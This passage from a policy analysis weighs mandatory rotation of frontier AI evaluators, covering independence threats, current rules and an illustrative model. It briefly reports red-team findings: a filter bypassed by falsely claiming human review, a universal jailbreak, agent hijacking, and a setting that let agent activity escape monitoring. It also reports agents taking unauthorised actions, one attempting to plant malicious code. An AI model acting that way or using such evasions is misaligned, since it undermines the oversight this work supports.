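That could change quickly. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and proposed embedding outside evaluators in companies to verify that they were doing so. He committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement of this kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give evaluators employee-like access too.

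Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer changes its monitoring all the time, so the findings of a three-week visit soon go out of date. This is a good argument, but continuous assessment would also create the long relationships that rotation rules are meant to prevent.

### How many evaluators there are

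At least seven organisations have publicly tested leading models before release or worked inside a developer:

| Area | Outside government | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and misalignment | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research | UK AI Security Institute |
| Biology | SecureBio | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Cyber | Irregular | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

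Autonomy here means a model's ability to carry out long tasks without help, and misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo Research specialises in detecting models that deceive their users or developers. The company Irregular tests how well models can hack.

The two government institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, so it is probably the largest evaluator in the table. It also covers the widest range of subjects.

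Because testers specialise, a developer has far fewer than seven to choose from for any one kind of test. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had tested the model's autonomy, Apollo Research its tendency to deceive, SecureBio its abilities in biology and Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) its hacking. If OpenAI had needed to replace SecureBio, it could not have given the work to METR, which does not specialise in virology. The table lists only one organisation that a developer could hire for biology and one for cyber. A developer can't hire a government institute the way it hires an audit firm, because the institute sets its own priorities.

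Even fewer organisations have experience of embedded work. METR took part in both of the first assessments, and Redwood's researcher was there as METR's contractor, so it is debatable whether Redwood counts as a second experienced organisation. By comparison, four agencies had rated re-securitisations when the EU wrote its rotation rule for them, and all four did the same kind of work.

The table probably leaves out some capable organisations. Developers also commission tests that nobody publishes, and many other organisations test models after release. For example, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Booz Allen's head of AI complained that many existing evaluations measure only a model's performance and leave out things like how often it creates vulnerable software. Elon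 Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. This would add some very competent reviewers, but they would be examining their fiercest competitors.

By a stricter standard, there may be no fully competent evaluator. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing role. No team of three could meet that standard. It seems too demanding, since financial auditors do not need to know how to do every job at the companies they audit. They do bring in specialists for difficult questions, and Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that several evaluators could work together where one lacks the expertise.

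The number of available organisations also depends on the job. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and the evidence for them. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in a wide definition of who can do this work, but the distinction is sound. A firm needs no expertise in biology to check whether a developer ran the safety tests it had promised, so many firms could do this, including the Big Four, but far fewer could judge whether the tests were any good.

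### Threats to evaluators' independence

Some of the worries about AI evaluators concern familiarity, while others are closer to what the accountants' ethics code calls self-interest and intimidation.

The most obvious problem is access. In many countries a company's auditor has a legal right to see its records, but AI evaluators mostly depend on an invitation from the developer. Anthropic's safety policy provides for external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for it "when available and feasible". A developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions could decline to invite it back, whereas a company that dismisses its auditor at least worries investors.

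There is no public evidence that a developer has punished an evaluator in this way, although an evaluator that softened its report to avoid punishment would leave no evidence either. The public record does show that the OpenAI investigation was restricted in scope. METR responds to concerns about censorship by stating at the front of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard against redaction, but it does not cover what may have happened outside the seven days the team could examine.

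Anthropic's right to redact is also in dispute. Amodei's proposal would let the company remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right in a first proposal already concedes too much. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Some redaction is unavoidable, since a report that explained exactly how to evade a company's monitoring would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep editorial control and disclose whether a redaction affects their conclusions, much as METR did.

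Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, whose founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier worked at OpenAI. Someone who has worked at a developer knows where to look for problems, but may accept former colleagues' explanations more readily. Moves from evaluators to developers may be a greater risk, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to please it. Developers compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more.

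Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, but as a way to protect developers' trade secrets. A clause that kept evaluators from joining a competitor would not stop them from joining the company they were assessing. Developers and evaluators could fairly easily copy the one-year wait for senior American bank examiners.

The field is so small that testers and people at the AI companies often know each other well. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable answer about the August report, but less so about any future work at OpenAI. The accountants' ethics code keeps people off an audit team if their spouse is a director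 of the client. A similar rule for AI testing would exclude one person from one company's assessments, a much smaller loss than excluding METR.

Critics also point to links between evaluators and the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to work on the problems where they can do the most good and has long counted AI among them. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from the developers are well suited to judging what models can do. Both points seem right. It is unclear which way the shared outlook would bias an evaluator. Many people in the movement took up this work because they think AI is dangerous, which could make them too harsh on a developer rather than too lenient.

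Embedded assessments could also create new friendships. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These are predictions, but bank supervision offers some support for them. A New York Fed supervisor had seen capture set in within three weeks. METR's employee spent the same length of time at Anthropic and still reported previously unknown problems, so capture evidently does not always happen that quickly.

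Charnock and colleagues treat familiarity with a developer's systems as an advantage, because an evaluator who already knows the systems can respond faster to an incident. Mandatory rotation would give up some of that familiarity for the sake of independence, as it does in financial auditing.

Payment is less of a problem than in auditing, at least for now. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits for its tests. An evaluator funded by donations has no fee to lose, but if its donors value it for its access to developers' models, losing that access could reduce its donations.

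Other evaluators are businesses with clients, and paid work is likely to become more common as rules start to require audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, argues that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't. Like Desai, the auditor has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is plausible. New financial auditors in Italy and Spain offered large discounts to win clients, and a developer that wants a quick, cheap and favourable report would get one more easily where nobody has defined what a proper assessment involves.

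### What the current rules require

Illinois has gone furthest in making outside scrutiny compulsory. Its frontier AI law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028 they must also hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with that part of the law.

The audit provision, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, contains no limit on tenure, and law firms mention none in their summaries of the act. A developer happy with its first auditor could apparently keep it indefinitely. The provision concerns compliance, so an auditor might be able to satisfy it by comparing the developer's conduct with its published framework, without testing a model. If so, assurance firms could do much of the work, and the shortage of specialist evaluators would matter less.

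The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring testing. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. Models that are similar to, or safer than, ones already known to be safe enough are exempt. A developer is also exempt if it starts looking early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

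The code has no tenure limit, but its second exception is relevant to any future rotation rule. The drafters evidently expected that evaluators might be hard to find, and the exception allows for a shortage, whereas the re-securitisation rule eases when an originator already uses several agencies. The weakness is that a developer unenthusiastic about outside testing might not search hard for an evaluator.

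In the United States, the main national commitment is voluntary. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control that companies should have: internal controls over their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

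The two-page document sets almost no terms for the external auditor. Desai points out that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without a definition of independence, there is no limit on tenure, so each company can decide how long to keep its auditor.

Each of the six companies has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold a meeting of its board committee by the end of January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. No date has been fixed for the auditors to finish their work. The White House published these commitments on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to choose auditors, though some may already have had one in mind. METR could take on this role only if somebody else paid for it, so the specialist non-profits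 may lose the work to firms that charge fees.

The most detailed terms come from an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Others work for METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which could gain from greater demand for evaluators. The letter sets out five conditions:

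- Evaluators must be independent. A developer may not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
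- Developers must not retaliate against them, for instance with lawsuits, and their funding should be secure even if they publish something unflattering.
- They should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

These conditions deal thoroughly with self-interest and intimidation. The first also requires evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, which would cover a marriage or a recent job. But the letter sets no tenure limit or cooling-off period, and a developer may still pay for its own assessment, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

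Like joint audits, embedding several organisations at each developer would bring in more than one opinion without forcing any evaluator to leave. But it would quickly exhaust the supply of evaluators. If each of the six companies in the White House accord embedded two organisations to examine biological risks, they would have 12 positions to fill, and SecureBio is the only specialist outside government with a public record of testing leading models for those risks before release.

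## Would changing the evaluator improve frontier AI testing?

Limiting evaluators' tenure would improve testing if they become more reluctant to report problems over time, and if their replacements can find problems about as well. Nobody has shown either for frontier AI. Evaluators haven't worked with developers long enough to reveal a gradual decline in reporting, and for some kinds of testing there is no obvious replacement evaluator. There is more evidence on the learning curve for new evaluators, but most of it comes from developers and evaluators who are happy with the current arrangements.

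### What repeated testing has added

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built before they attacked the released version. They found two security flaws, and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computers the agent was using.

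The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI for longer. It began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through two product releases that summer. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built test versions based on AISI's earlier findings. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI concludes that ongoing work can go deeper than a single test before release.

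In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reports much the same experience with both institutes. It says sustained work lets outsiders "develop deep system expertise and uncover more complex vulnerabilities". For example, the testers found that they could get past an early filter by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different requests, and Anthropic restructured its defences in response.

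These accounts are credible about what the testers found, but weak evidence that long service was the reason. Both companies published them on the same day, about partners they had chosen, and neither compared those partners with a new team. The testers also had unusually good access, including models without safeguards and internal documents. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits that access. A newcomer with the same access might have done as well. In practice, though, a developer may give this much access only to testers it has come to trust, so a newcomer might start with less.

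METR's investigation at OpenAI shows the learning curve in more detail, because METR recorded what changed between its three visits. On the first visit, the investigators struggled to get OpenAI's model to analyse the records because its cybersecurity filters interfered. They also thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had organised much of the other agents' work.

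After the second visit, the investigators tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and succeeded with only three. They concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing from their records, and OpenAI then gave them a much fuller set. So part of the improvement came from better data rather than from experience. But the investigators knew what to ask for because of the earlier visits, and a new team on the third visit would probably have repeated some of their mistakes.

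AI evaluators may need much less time to get to know a client than auditors of large companies, who say they need two or three years. At Anthropic, METR's employee, an outsider, found within three weeks that changing one setting made the company's monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, which could then escape monitoring. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The OpenAI visits also spanned less than three weeks.

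The time a new evaluator needs to set up still matters, because evaluators often have so little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks with a model before release. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, an evaluator can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. A new evaluator that spends three days of a five-day test getting its software to work has only two days left to look for problems. Giving newcomers more time would help, but it could delay a release, so developers may resist it.

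### Why a change may cost less than in auditing

A frontier developer's systems change much faster than an ordinary company's warehouses and subsidiaries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If an evaluator's knowledge goes out of date as fast as its conclusions do, a developer loses little by replacing the evaluator.

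But evaluators' knowledge of a developer probably stays useful for longer than their conclusions do. When Anthropic restructured its defences, the old attacks may have stopped working, but the testers still knew why the company had made the change and which weaknesses it was meant to remove. A newcomer would have to learn the new system without that history. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish fast-changing software from governance and safety culture, which change more slowly. An evaluator's knowledge of which managers take warnings seriously might stay useful for years.

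A new evaluator will also bring different tests. An evaluator that has attacked the same safeguards for three years may have run out of ideas, and a developer may have become good at passing its tests without becoming much safer. By the end of UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, for instance, a successful universal attack required sophisticated techniques and many attempts that OpenAI's filters would have flagged. AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, which is the most likely explanation. But AISI's results alone could not rule out that a team with different methods would have found an easy attack.

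AI tools may shorten the learning curve further. AI analysis helped the investigators at OpenAI understand the incident far faster than they could have without it. But the AI agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. People who already know a developer's records are more likely to notice that something is missing.

### A model of how long an evaluator should stay

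Multiplying the chance of discovery by the chance of reporting, as in DeAngelo's definition of quality, can show how these considerations combine. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured either chance for an AI evaluator. Suppose a new evaluator discovers 60 per cent of serious problems in its first year, 70 per cent in its second and 80 per cent from then on. It reports 95 per cent of what it finds in the first year, and this share falls by two percentage points a year as the evaluator grows closer to the developer. The last column of the table gives the average quality if the evaluator leaves at the end of that year and an equally good one replaces it.

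| Year | Discovery | Reporting | Quality that year | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.651 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.728 | 0.650 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.712 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.696 | 0.671 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.680 | 0.673 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.664 | 0.672 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

Quality is highest in the third year, but a six-year term gives the highest average quality. An evaluator is worth keeping for another year as long as that year's quality will be above the average so far. Quality in year six is 0.680, above the average of 0.671 for the first five years, but in year seven it falls to 0.664, below the six-year average of 0.673.

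The exact length of the term hardly matters, since any limit between four and ten years gives an average within about 2 per cent of the best. A legislator who accepts these numbers should worry more about whether the new evaluator is as good as the old one than about whether to choose five years or eight.

### When the only successor is weaker

Suppose that only one other organisation can do the work. It discovers 45 per cent of problems in its first year, 55 per cent in its second and 60 per cent after that. Its reporting rate starts at the same level as the first evaluator's and falls in the same way. Its average quality over six years is 0.509, compared with 0.673 for the first evaluator.

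Replacing the first evaluator after six years would therefore make testing much worse. Its quality would still be 0.664 in year seven and would stay above the successor's average until year 17, when it would drop to 0.504. If the law made the two take turns of six years each, average quality over the first 12 years would be 0.591. Keeping the first evaluator for all 12 would give 0.648, even though by the end it would be reporting only 73 per cent of what it found.

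The next table changes one assumption at a time. The middle column assumes that equally good successors are always available. The last column gives the year in which the first evaluator falls below the weaker successor's six-year average.

| Assumption | Best term | Falls below weaker successor |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 years | Year 17 |
| Reporting falls by 0.01 a year | 8 years | Year 31 |
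| Reporting falls by 0.05 a year | 4 years | Year 9 |
| Half of what an evaluator learns expires | 5 years | Year 16 |
| All of what it learns expires | 1 year | Year 15 |
| New tests add 0.10 to a newcomer's first-year discovery | 5 years | Year 16 |

In the rows on expiry, evaluators keep their first-year ability but gain only half as much from experience, or nothing at all. This matters a great deal when good successors are available, because an evaluator that learns nothing lasting might as well leave after a year. It matters very little if the only successor is weaker, because that successor's main disadvantage is less skill at testing, which remains even when the current evaluator's client-specific knowledge expires.

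The assumption about the successor's ability therefore decides whether a six-year limit helps. In every row of the table, the limit would replace the first evaluator with a worse one. To reverse that result, reporting would have to fall by about 0.07 a year, so that by year seven the first evaluator was withholding nearly half of the problems it found. Even if the successor's discovery rates were only a tenth lower than the first evaluator's, changing evaluators would not help until year 11.

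The model's assumption that reluctance to report grows with tenure may be wrong. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions. It objected to redactions only when it thought them fairly important. It also left out some unflattering claims, although it says these were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

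METR also admits that its investigators in the OpenAI case knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions in both reports.

METR's worry about future access is a real threat to independence, but it is closer to self-interest than to familiarity. A successor would need access just as much, and a new organisation with no reputation might need it more, since being shut out by one large developer could force it to close. If every evaluator reports 85 per cent of what it finds, however long it has served, quality in the model never falls and there is no reason to rotate. The remedy would be to give evaluators a right of access that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

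A fixed term might still help a little, as it did in Lennox's example, because an evaluator that has to leave anyway has less to lose by annoying the developer. But the evaluator would presumably want to return after its cooling-off period, and in the meantime to work for other developers, who will have read its last report.

### How many evaluators a rule would need

The calculation for rating agencies also gives the minimum number of evaluators a developer needs in each area of testing, such as biology or hacking. If T is the maximum term and C is the cooling-off period, the number is 1 + C ÷ T, with C ÷ T rounded up to a whole number.

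With a three-year term and a four-year cooling-off period, C ÷ T is one and a third, which rounds up to two, so the developer needs three evaluators. The first serves in years one to three and must stay away until the end of year seven. The second serves in years four to six. Neither may do the work in year seven, so a third evaluator must take over.

A six-year term with the same cooling-off period would need only two evaluators. A one-year term, which is optimal in the model if knowledge expires completely, would need five. So the faster knowledge expires, the stronger the case for short terms, which require more evaluators.

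These are minimums, and every evaluator has to be competent, free of conflicts of interest and acceptable to the developer. Biology and hacking each have only one experienced specialist outside government, so even a ten-year limit would eventually leave a developer with nobody experienced to hire in those areas.

The number of evaluators needed also depends on how many developers each one can serve at once. If there are D developers and an evaluator can serve k at once, each area needs at least D ÷ k evaluators, rounded up, with or without rotation. The field as a whole needs the larger of this number and the one from the rotation formula.

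Rotation increases the number of evaluators needed only when a few evaluators each serve many developers. With a three-year term and a four-year cooling-off period, the six companies in the White House accord would need three evaluators instead of one if each evaluator could serve all six. If each could serve two, the companies would need three evaluators with or without rotation, because the evaluators could swap clients every three years. If each could serve only one, the companies would need six either way.

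METR assessed four developers within about a month for its pilot, and its website also names Amazon as a participant in its pilot assessments. METR could cover that many because it relied on testing models and on information from the companies. Keeping people inside each company all year would take far more staff. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to take people off other work, including pre-release testing. If continuous embedded assessment becomes normal, the field will need many more evaluators anyway, which would make a rotation rule much easier to satisfy.

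Mandatory rotation might also help create the new evaluators it requires. An organisation that knows a large contract will become available in 2032 has a reason to start hiring biologists. But the European audit reform gave smaller audit firms the same incentive, and the Big Four still dominate. Newcomers also need opportunities to gain experience. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and forming consortia. Either would do more to produce a competent successor than a deadline alone.

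### More people with access to secrets

Each change of evaluator also gives another organisation access to information that hackers and rival developers want. Financial auditors learn secrets too, but a leaked sales forecast does much less harm than a leaked method for bypassing the safeguards on a model that can help design a biological weapon.

Keeping such secrets takes a lot of preparation. METR (2026) reports that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made the model. Only the researchers testing a model can see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions, and the rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title displayed outside a room or a bet on a public prediction market. Every new evaluator would need similar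 safeguards before a developer could safely give it access.

Even an experienced evaluator can make security mistakes. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had had two security incidents that spring. In March an attacker stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before METR noticed. A researcher had put an AI-written program online, and a fault in it had switched off the login check.

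In May a group of hackers, who may have been looking for access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some results from unreleased models. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes the hackers got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a head of security. A new organisation with less money and no such experience would be an easier target.

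Rotation gives more organisations access to a developer's secrets, so thieves have more targets. Under a three-year term with a four-year cooling-off period, three evaluators would have learned those secrets within nine years, instead of one. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking something serious in a given year (an invented figure), the yearly risk would rise from 2 per cent to almost 6 per cent once all three had held the role. This overstates the risk from former evaluators, because they lose their access and can delete their files, and what their staff remember goes out of date. If knowledge goes out of date so quickly that little is lost by replacing an evaluator, old secrets are also less valuable to a thief.

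Evaluators could also unintentionally carry ideas from one developer to another. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about organisations that assess several companies. METR already works with several developers at once, so rotation would not create the problem, but it would regularly send people who know one company's systems well to evaluate its competitors. A developer might reasonably ask evaluators to wait a year before moving to a competitor. If there were six developers and each evaluator served one at a time for a three-year term, this wait would raise the number of evaluators needed in each area from six to eight, because a quarter of them would always be waiting.

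Embedded assessments reduce some of these risks. The evaluator can work on the developer's computers, in its offices, without taking any material away. Charnock and colleagues argue that this is safer than sending access credentials over the internet to an evaluator whose security may be poor. Rotation would therefore be less dangerous for embedded work than for remote testing, although embedded evaluators also learn more and will remember it after they leave.

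Security concerns can also exclude an evaluator that a developer already knows well. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing a Financial Times story, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Only selected American organisations could use the model, because of its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology.

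Security may not be the whole explanation. The previous version, Mythos 5, was also restricted to American organisations, but AISI still tested it. Weeks before the new release, AISI reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. There is no public evidence that Anthropic excluded AISI because of that report, and it could have had good reason to be careful after such an incident. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is protecting a dangerous model or avoiding a strict tester. Under a rotation rule, developers would have to decide every few years whether to admit a new evaluator, and each time they could refuse for reasons that nobody outside could check.

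## Weaker forms of rotation for frontier AI testing

A strict limit on tenure does harm when the only available replacement is a weaker evaluator. A milder rule might still reduce familiarity without losing a good evaluator. Researchers have discussed such rules for frontier AI only briefly, as part of wider proposals.

### What researchers have proposed

Charnock and colleagues list rotation among possible safeguards for embedded assessments. Evaluators would "rotate between successive reviews", which should make them less likely to grow too close to one developer. The drawbacks are that newcomers must learn the developer's systems and that the field needs enough evaluators. Where there are too few, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff of the evaluation organisation who do not work inside the developer periodically review the findings.

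However, the same paper recommends continuous assessment, which has no successive reviews to rotate between. Continuous assessment lets evaluators build up knowledge of the developer's systems instead of starting again each time, and check months later whether a fix still works. Rotation would lose much of that. The independence terms Charnock and colleagues want now are editorial control, disclosure of conflicts and no significant commercial ties, but not rotation.

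The conflict is smaller if individual staff rotate while the organisation stays the same. Charnock and colleagues do not specify whether they mean people or organisations, but individuals rotate in all their precedents, which come from nuclear power, bank supervision and American auditing. A nuclear plant always has inspectors on site, although none may stay more than seven years. An evaluation organisation could do the same, and each quarterly report would be a natural point for a handover.

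Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors instead of "a small set of repeat auditors". This would bring in more expertise and methods, and limit the damage if one auditor failed. But they also define four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit can give, and the third relies on several accredited auditors working with the same company for years.

Both aims are sensible, but long engagements leave few openings for newcomers. If each of the six companies in the White House accord hired two auditors for five years at a time, the 12 positions would produce about 2.4 openings a year, and the existing auditor would be the favourite for many of them. If each company instead commissioned a separate review every quarter, there would be 24 openings a year, but the work would be much shallower. Brundage and colleagues partly solve this by letting a lead auditor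 bring in specialist subcontractors, so newcomers could gain experience without running an audit.

Their third level also protects against a captured auditor without replacing anyone, as long as at least one of the company's auditors is honest and competent. This is less reassuring if the auditors all think alike. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and developers' staff share so many friends and ideas that the field could become a "monoculture". As a remedy, Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent fund administrator assign evaluators to companies. This would remove the developer's power to choose its evaluator, but would not by itself limit how long the evaluator stays.

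### Five milder designs

The last column of this table gives the minimum number of organisations one developer would need in one area of testing, such as biology.

| Design | Threat it addresses | Main cost | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lead from the same organisation | Personal familiarity | A slower first year for each lead | 1 |
| Outside review of the files | Familiarity and some self-interest | Another organisation sees the secrets | 2, one of them part-time |
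| Overlap year with a handover | Familiarity | Paying two evaluators for a year | 2 or 3 |
| One risk area at a time | Familiarity in that area | A learning curve in one area | 2 |
| Limit that waits for enough evaluators | Familiarity, once it starts | None until it starts | About 4 or 5 |

### A new lead from the same organisation

In the simplest design, a developer keeps the same evaluator, but the evaluator changes the person leading that work every three or four years. This doesn't require a second organisation, so evaluators could start now.

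METR could rotate its team at Anthropic one member at a time. It placed six people there in October 2026, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If one member left every six months, the whole team would change in three years, but five of the six would always have at least six months' experience of the company. METR would need two new people a year. With teams of six at six developers, it would need 12, which would be hard for a small organisation to find.

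Research on audit partners suggests that changing the lead partner does little harm and may help a little. The benefit could be smaller at an AI evaluator. In an organisation of a few dozen people, the new lead has the same donors as the old one, the same need for access and many of the same friends. The two may well still work closely together, so pointing out a serious omission in an earlier report would embarrass both a colleague and the organisation.

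The illustrative model of discovery and reporting can show how much this matters. An evaluator that stays for 12 years with the same lead has an average quality of 0.648. Now suppose that it changes its lead every four years, and that each new lead's first year lowers discovery from 80 to 75 per cent. The result depends on how much of the evaluator's growing reluctance to report problems is personal to the lead:

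| Share of the reluctance that leaves with the lead | Average quality over 12 years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.642 |
| Half | 0.673 |
| All | 0.705 |

Replacing the lead evaluator does enough good to offset its drawbacks if only about 11 per cent of evaluators' reluctance is personal. That low threshold makes the change worth trying, but if evaluators hold back mainly because they fear losing access, a new lead will hold back too.

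### Outside review of the files

An evaluator could also stay in place while a reviewer from another organisation regularly reads its working papers. The reviewer would see test results, interview notes and drafts, and judge whether the published conclusions follow from them. American audit inspectors do much the same.

A reviewer with the files could, for example, judge METR's reasons for leaving some unflattering claims out of its study of four developers, which the public can't do.

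Outsiders can reach critical conclusions from documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report and other material, and METR found the evidence generally clear. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was harsher, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR was checking a developer's work in both cases, but checking another evaluator's would be similar. METR also used non-public information from a previous review, so experience of the company helps even when reviewing documents.

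Outside review should make the evaluator more careful too, because it raises the chance of exposure. In the loan officer example, admitting a problem meant a loss of 2 and being exposed meant a loss of 8, so honesty was the better choice once the chance of exposure passed 25 per cent. A reviewer with an even chance of noticing an omission in any file it reads would have to read more than half of the files to pass that threshold. But if the reviewer's verdict were public and a bad one could lead to the evaluator losing its accreditation, the loss from exposure might be 40, and reading just over a tenth of the files would be enough. Raising the penalty for exposure may therefore be cheaper than reading more files.

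Which files are reviewed also matters. Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate panel of evaluators to review disputed findings. That would help with unfair criticism, but companies won't dispute reports that are too lenient. Random selection is better for catching those, and Kalkar and colleagues also want an oversight body to check a random sample of evaluations.

A reviewer can't find evidence that the evaluator never collected, so a file can look complete even if the evaluator avoided an awkward subject. Rules that protect the developer's secrets could also require the file to be destroyed, since Charnock and colleagues mention deleting evaluators' notes as one way to handle sensitive material. They also mention having a third party hold the notes in escrow, which would suit outside review much better. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record enough of their evidence and reasoning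 for another auditor to repeat the work.

Repeating everything would be expensive. The AI analysis for the OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, so repeating a tenth of it might cost $40,000. One reviewing organisation could probably cover several developers, because it would not need staff inside each company all year.

In such a small field, though, evaluators would probably end up reviewing each other, and any two that did would have a reason to be lenient. Three could review in a circle, so that none reviews its own reviewer, but they might still share the same blind spots. Charnock and colleagues' fallback is review by the evaluator's own staff who are not embedded with the developer, which avoids the need for a second organisation. These reviewers don't have friends among the developer's staff, but they depend on the developer's goodwill as much as the embedded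 team does.

### An overlap year with a written handover

Changing organisations is easier if the new evaluator works beside the old one during an overlap year, the old evaluator's last. The old evaluator also writes a handover that explains how the developer's systems fit together, which problems remain open and where the records are incomplete. A successor at OpenAI could learn from the handover on its first day that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, which METR's investigators discovered only on their third visit.

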